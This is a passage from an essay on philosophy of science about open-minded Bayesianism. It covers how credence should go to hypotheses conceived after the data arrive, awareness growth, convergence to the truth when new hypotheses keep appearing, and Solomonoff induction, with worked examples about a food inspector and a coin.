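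Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that the reservoir can't run low if τ has no definite value. They say we may imagine τ as close to 1 as we like, but grant that the objection returns once someone gives it a number. Sterkenburg and de Heide find it unclear what an indefinite prior is. If τ has a value that the inspector doesn't know, that value still limits how much probability she can take from the catch-all. She can give contaminated strips the same prior as the two kitchen hypotheses only if τ was initially more than 1/3. If τ has no value, it is unclear whether it sets any limit. The reply avoids Earman's objection by giving up the idea of a limited stock of probability, which was the point of comparing the catch-all to a reservoir.

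Another drawback, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept, is that all support is relative to the current context. Suppose that the inspector next thinks of an infected sauce that the cook put on all five of her dishes. This explains the five positives just as well as contaminated strips do. If all four hypotheses have equal priors, the probability of contaminated strips falls from 0.9997 to about 0.5, although she has run no more tests. Her earlier figure was correct assuming that the true hypothesis was among the first three. But it did not measure how confident she should be that the strips were contaminated, which she needs to know before she accuses anyone.

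Sterkenburg and de Heide mention the worry that an account without absolute credences may no longer be coherent enough to count as Bayesian, and refer to a 2016 reply by Glymour. They answer that statisticians routinely calculate probabilities within a model without committing themselves to its truth. Howson was blunter in 1988, replying "so what?" to the charge that a person's probabilities might be inconsistent over time. This is a reasonable defense of a method for comparing hypotheses, but it is less convincing as an account of scientists' beliefs, since physicists came to believe general relativity, not just to rank it above its known rivals.

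Earman's other objection was that shaving off does not fit scientific revolutions, in which the space of possibilities itself changes. Wenmackers and Romeijn can accommodate many such changes because their catch-all contains every way of assigning probabilities to the possible observations, apart from those that the stated hypotheses already cover. A theory that nobody could have imagined was therefore in the catch-all all along, provided that it concerns the same observations. The framework could cover Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, for example, because astronomers had already measured the orbit. However, the catch-all leaves out theories about new kinds of observation. The inspector's possible observations are sequences of positive and negative tests, so if someone invented a test that distinguished between strains of salmonella, hypotheses about the frequency of each strain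 would have no place in her catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that they have not dealt with such changes, and that these are generally more radical than changes of theory.

### Must the old ratios stay the same?

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) defend the same rule for preserving ratios in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They observe that discoveries often expand the range of possibilities. For example, when Europeans first encountered syphilis, they had to take account of a consequence of sex that nobody had considered. Karni and Vierø derive from axioms about rational choice that adding new possibilities lowers the probability of each old one by the same proportion.

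The rule is less secure than conditionalization. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, notes that epistemologists have varied arguments for their account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not generally require preserving ratios. They describe someone who knows that tonight's film is in French or German, and has considered only thrillers and comedies. She thinks German is twice as likely as French, and then realizes that the film could be a drama. The rule requires her to go on thinking German twice as likely. But suppose she gives drama a probability of 0.4 and believes that nine dramas in ten are French. The probability of a French film then rises from 0.33 to 0.56, which makes French more likely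 than German. The new possibility bears on the film's language, so there is no reason for the ratio to stay the same.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore limit the rule to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is irrelevant. A pair qualifies if the new possibility is incompatible with both propositions, or if supposing it true would not change the ratio of their probabilities. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) tests both the original rule and this restriction on two examples.

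In the first, a guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. She knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord also lives there, and she gives each a credence of 0.5 of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence in "tenant" is also 0.5. Then she realizes that there may be another tenant. "Landlord" and "tenant" were equally probable and still cover all the possibilities, so the original rule keeps both at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" were equally probable too, so Bob also stays at 0.5, which leaves a probability of 0 for the other tenant. The restriction solves this problem because the new possibility is incompatible with "landlord" and with "Bob" but not with "tenant", so only the ratio between the landlord and Bob has to stay the same. The guest might give 0.4 to each of them and 0.2 to the other tenant, which raises the probability of "tenant"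 to 0.6.

The second example has the same structure but calls for a different answer. Someone is about to watch a fair ten-pence coin being tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule keeps "heads" and "lion" equally probable, just as it did for the landlord and Bob, so "heads" has to drop below 0.5 when Stonehenge gets some probability. But the coin is fair, so "heads" should stay at 0.5 and the probability for Stonehenge should come entirely from "lion".

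Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will give the right results, and that we must also consider the attitudes people are disposed to have towards possibilities they are not yet aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead concludes from these cases that we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how to extend her credences to the new set.

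Wenmackers and Romeijn apply their rule only to mutually exclusive hypotheses, so they would not list "tenant" alongside "Bob". But this causes a problem in their own example. Contaminated strips are compatible with either kind of kitchen, so their careless-kitchen hypothesis must mean a careless kitchen with working strips. The inspector wants to know whether the kitchen is careless, whatever the state of her strips. Suppose contamination has a prior of 1/3 and is equally likely in either kind of kitchen. After five positives its posterior is 0.9997, divided equally between clean and careless kitchens. The total probability that the kitchen is careless is therefore about 0.5, and the ratio of careless to clean has fallen from 3.2 million to about 1.

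For these broader propositions, the rule works if the inspector applies it to her credences from before the tests, but not if she applies it to her credences from after them, because she would then remain almost certain that the kitchen was careless. She began with 0.5 for each kind of kitchen, and realizing that the strips might be contaminated gives her no reason to change that. It does change the probability of five positives, which is now about 0.33 for either kind of kitchen, so the results are almost no evidence of which kind it is. This favors going back to the priors, as in the vocal and hybrid versions, over rescaling the posteriors.

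## New hypotheses fitted to past data: can the learner still reach the truth?

The inspector's conclusion after five dishes depended heavily on her prior for contaminated strips, but the prior would matter less as she tested more. Bayesians often defend arbitrary priors by pointing out that enough evidence will lead a learner to the truth from almost any prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this can fail for every version of open-minded Bayesianism when new hypotheses keep arriving.

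### What a standard Bayesian can count on

Suppose a learner watches a series of coin tosses and divides her credence among a fixed list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every toss. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that if the true hypothesis is on her list with a positive prior, then with probability 1 her probabilities for future events come ever closer to the true ones. This may fail on some infinite sequences of tosses, but the true hypothesis gives the set of all such sequences a probability of 0.

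This is called strong merger with the truth. It covers even events that no finite series of tosses could settle, such as whether heads will come up infinitely often. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) discusses the complaint that such theorems are immodest, because they make an inquirer certain that she will reach the truth even about matters that finite evidence can never approximate. Sterkenburg and de Heide focus on weak merger, which requires only that the learner's probability for the next outcome converge on the true one. If the coin is fair, the learner's probability of heads on the next toss must approach 0.5. She need not identify the true hypothesis, since two hypotheses might disagree about the first hundred tosses and agree about all the rest.

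The guarantee holds because, if the true hypothesis has a positive prior a, the learner's probability for any sequence of outcomes is at least a times its true probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide adopt the term "a grain of the truth" for this condition. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses the same fact to limit the learner's errors. Suppose she receives a penalty of −log2 p for each outcome to which she gave probability p. However long the series runs, her total penalty exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most −log2 a. With a prior of 1/4, the excess is at most two bits for the entire series, so she cannot keep making large errors forever.

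### A fair coin and a stream of false hypotheses

An open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee if only finitely many new hypotheses arrive and the truth is on her final list. After the last one arrives, she is a standard Bayesian with a fixed list, so the theorem applies. But she doesn't know which hypothesis is the last, and whoever proposes them doesn't know when to stop.

If new hypotheses never stop arriving, the silent version fails easily. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner already has the correct hypothesis. She keeps adopting new hypotheses that give tails probability 1 on the next toss, and assigns each a posterior of 0.2. Each time, her probability of tails is at least 0.2, twice what it should be. Requiring her to choose a prior instead of a posterior barely helps. After ten tosses with nine heads, a new hypothesis that fits all ten perfectly needs a prior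 of only 1/200 to get a posterior above 1/10.

Sterkenburg and de Heide give a counterexample to the hybrid version, which looks safer because new hypotheses must share the limited probability of the catch-all. They assume that the catch-all has a definite prior. Their example uses a fair coin, and the numbers below are one way to make it concrete.

The learner starts with a prior of 0.5 for the fair-coin hypothesis, which is true, and 0.5 for the catch-all. New hypotheses then arrive one after another. Each gives a probability of 1 to the exact sequence of tosses so far, 0.9 to heads on the next toss, and 0.5 to heads on every toss after that. Each gets half of the catch-all's remaining probability.

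| New hypothesis | Prior | Tosses since the previous arrival | Posterior on arrival | Learner's probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2nd | 1/8 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 3rd | 1/16 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10th | 1/2048 | 13 | 0.9996 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the fair-coin hypothesis gives the four tosses a likelihood of 1/16 and the new hypothesis gives them 1, so the new hypothesis has a posterior of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5/16) = 0.89. The later rows assume that every earlier prediction of heads came true. If some failed, the newest hypothesis has an even higher posterior. Between the arrivals of new hypotheses, the learner correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, because all her hypotheses give it that probability. But each new hypothesis moves her prediction away from 0.5 again, whatever sequence the coin produces, so her predictions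 never settle on the truth.

Smaller priors don't prevent this. Each toss halves the likelihood of the fair-coin hypothesis, while a hypothesis fitted to the tosses afterwards loses nothing. One more toss is therefore enough to make up for halving its prior. Let t_i be the number of tosses before the i-th new hypothesis arrives, and τ the catch-all's share once the true hypothesis is on the list. In the simplest case, where all the other hypotheses treat the coin as fair between arrivals, it is enough that:

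t_i − t_(i−1) > 1 + i − log2 τ

The i on the right compensates for i halvings of the prior, and −log2 τ compensates for the limited size of the catch-all. The remaining 1 makes the new hypothesis more than twice as probable as all the others together. With τ = 0.5, the first wait must be longer than three tosses and the tenth longer than twelve, and the waits in the table meet this condition. Reducing τ to one millionth would raise the minimum for each wait by only about 19 tosses.

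This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, even though the fair-coin hypothesis never loses its prior of 0.5. Each time the learner revises her priors, she calculates as if the new hypothesis had been on the list from the start. She made her earlier predictions without it, so it gets credit for predictions that nobody made. Judged by the predictions she did make, she loses an average of at least half a bit to the fair-coin hypothesis each time a new hypothesis arrives, and about three-quarters of a bit at the later arrivals. The gap between her total penalty and that of the fair-coin hypothesis therefore grows without limit, whereas a grain of the truth would have kept it below a fixed number of bits.

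The tenth hypothesis in the table has the kind of tiny prior that Earman thought would leave later theories unable to compete, yet it ends up with almost all the learner's credence. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the danger is instead that new theories keep getting too much credence. The two worries are compatible, because a low prior is a real handicap for a theory that must gain support through its predictions but hardly any handicap for one fitted to a long record of past data.

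It is less clear how much this matters for science. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists don't adopt a new hypothesis every few observations, especially when the current ones are doing well. They reply that a test for when to look further would still have to balance the risk of missing a better hypothesis against the risk of admitting a false one. The result is a worst case, but its main assumption is that new hypotheses fit the past data, and people who devise a hypothesis after seeing the data usually make sure that it does.

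### The forward-looking Bayesian

Under the proposed repair, the learner ignores how well a new hypothesis fits past data. She instead sets its likelihood on that data equal to the product of the probabilities she assigned to each observation beforehand. This treats the hypothesis as having predicted exactly as well as she did, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior. The idea comes from competitive online learning, which studies ways to combine the predictions of many forecasters.

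With the contaminated strips, it works as follows. Before she thought of them, the inspector gave the two kinds of kitchen equal priors, so her probability for five positives was about 0.00016. The contaminated-strips hypothesis really gives them a likelihood of 1, but she now uses 0.00016 instead. If all three hypotheses have a prior of 1/3:

P(strips | five old positives) = (1/3 × 0.00016) / (1/3 × 0.00016 + 1/3 × 0.00032) = 1/3

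The careless kitchen has almost all of the other 2/3. If she then orders a sixth dish and it also tests positive, the real likelihoods apply:

P(strips | one further positive) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.71

A second new positive raises the probability to 0.93, and a fifth raises it to 0.9994. The hybrid inspector had already reached 0.9997 before ordering anything more.

In the coin example, the first new hypothesis now arrives with a probability of 1/3 and moves the learner's probability of heads to 0.63. The tenth arrives with about 0.0005 and moves it to 0.5002. The errors shrink toward zero because the new hypotheses' probabilities on arrival shrink along with their priors. All the new hypotheses together can at most halve the share of the fair-coin hypothesis, since their priors come out of the catch-all's 0.5. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, in general, such a learner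 weakly merges with the truth once someone has formulated it, even if false hypotheses keep arriving forever.

They also tried limiting the total posterior probability that new hypotheses may receive. This restores weak merger too, but they regard it as mainly a technical device. They prefer the rule about likelihoods because it keeps the idea of a catch-all and because they find it sensible independently of the theorem. A hypothesis can't have made predictions before anyone formulated it, so they think it natural to judge it only on data that come in afterwards. The rule also avoids counting the old data twice if those data already influenced the choice of prior.

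### What happens to old evidence

The drawback of this repair is that old evidence no longer confirms a new theory. The five positive tests led the inspector to suspect the strips, but they do not raise the probability that the strips are contaminated. Likewise, a forward-looking physicist in 1915 would have given general relativity no credit for Mercury's orbit beyond what she had already put into its prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to explain how old data support new theories, and this repair gives up that explanation to secure convergence.

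Overfitting is a good reason to discount old evidence, but a stronger one for some theories than for others. A hypothesis that lists the past tosses could have been written to match any sequence, so its perfect fit doesn't support it, whereas general relativity had nothing to adjust. The forward-looking rule treats the two alike. In effect, it extends Eells's verdict on theories designed around the evidence to every theory proposed after the evidence.

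The inspector could still choose a higher prior because the strips explain her results so well. The old tests would then count, but only informally, and the framework would not specify how much. Her position would be similar to the one she had under the silent version, except that the catch-all now limits how much probability she can assign.

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove convergence for predictions of the next outcome. They conjecture that strong merger holds as well, but they have not proved it, nor have they proved convergence for predictions a fixed number of steps ahead. Longer forecasts are harder because the learner's present list omits hypotheses that may arrive before the forecast period ends. Their theorem also treats the new hypotheses, and the probabilities the learner will give them, as a fixed function of the data. They admit that this fits awkwardly with the idea that she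 is free to decide as she goes. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, though, because even for a standard Bayesian the sequences on which convergence fails depend on the rest of the list and on the exact priors.

The theorem also does not show that a rational person must use the forward-looking rule. Pettigrew holds that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities considerably less than our response to new evidence. If he is right, both inspectors may be rational, and the choice between their approaches depends on whether one cares more about using the data already collected or about guarding against an endless stream of overfitted hypotheses.

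*Open-Minded Orthodox Bayesianism by Epsilon-Conditionalization* (Raidl 2020) stays closer to ordinary conditionalization. Sterkenburg and de Heide mention it as an alternative whose framework does not deal explicitly with statistical hypotheses, so their counterexamples do not directly apply to it.

### Giving every computable hypothesis a prior

Another approach avoids new hypotheses by including them all at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It covers every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and sets the prior of each by its complexity:

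P(H) = 2^(−K(H))

Here K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes H, and each additional bit halves the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter say that this formally solves the problem of new theories, because the list already contains any reasonable hypothesis. A scientist who can consider only a few hypotheses at a time gives each new one the prior it would have had all along, then updates on all the old data, so old evidence counts in full. The rule also supplies the prior that Wenmackers and Romeijn left open.

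It also penalizes overfitting in proportion to the amount of data fitted. The tenth hypothesis in the coin example arrives after 85 tosses. A program that lists 85 random tosses needs roughly 85 bits, so the hypothesis gets a prior of around 2^−85, instead of the 2^−11 that the hybrid learner gave it. The fair-coin hypothesis is simple and has a much larger prior, but gives the tosses a likelihood of 2^−85, so the tenth hypothesis gains no advantage over it by fitting them perfectly. "The strips always give a positive result" keeps the benefit of its fit because its description stays short however many dishes the inspector has tested. The forward-looking rule does not distinguish between these two kinds of fit as well.

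No program can calculate K(H) for every hypothesis, and the full sum over hypotheses is also incomputable. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. Sterkenburg points out that changing the machine can alter the probability of a given sequence by any factor. He also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains why the method converges. The proof requires every hypothesis on the list to have a positive prior probability, and many other priors meet that requirement.

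Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 why a computable method could not do the same job. For any computable rule that predicts a series of heads and tails, we can construct a sequence in which each outcome is one to which the rule gave a probability of no more than 0.5. If the rule gives heads 0.7, for example, the next outcome is tails. A program can carry out this construction, so the sequence is computable, but the rule never learns to predict it. Every computable prior therefore leaves out some computable hypothesis, which a learner who started with that prior might later need to add.

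Putnam's argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's theory, because the theory is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter say the theory can still serve as a "gold standard", much as a complete search of all possible games defines perfect chess even though no computer could carry it out. Sterkenburg thinks the difficulty is more serious. A program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on Solomonoff's predictions, but it can't compute how close each one is. To make a prediction, someone has to decide when to stop. If they use a computable rule to decide, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Rathmanner and Hutter's convergence theorems concern the complete list of hypotheses, so they don't guarantee that a scientist who works with part of the list, and adds hypotheses over time, will reach the truth.
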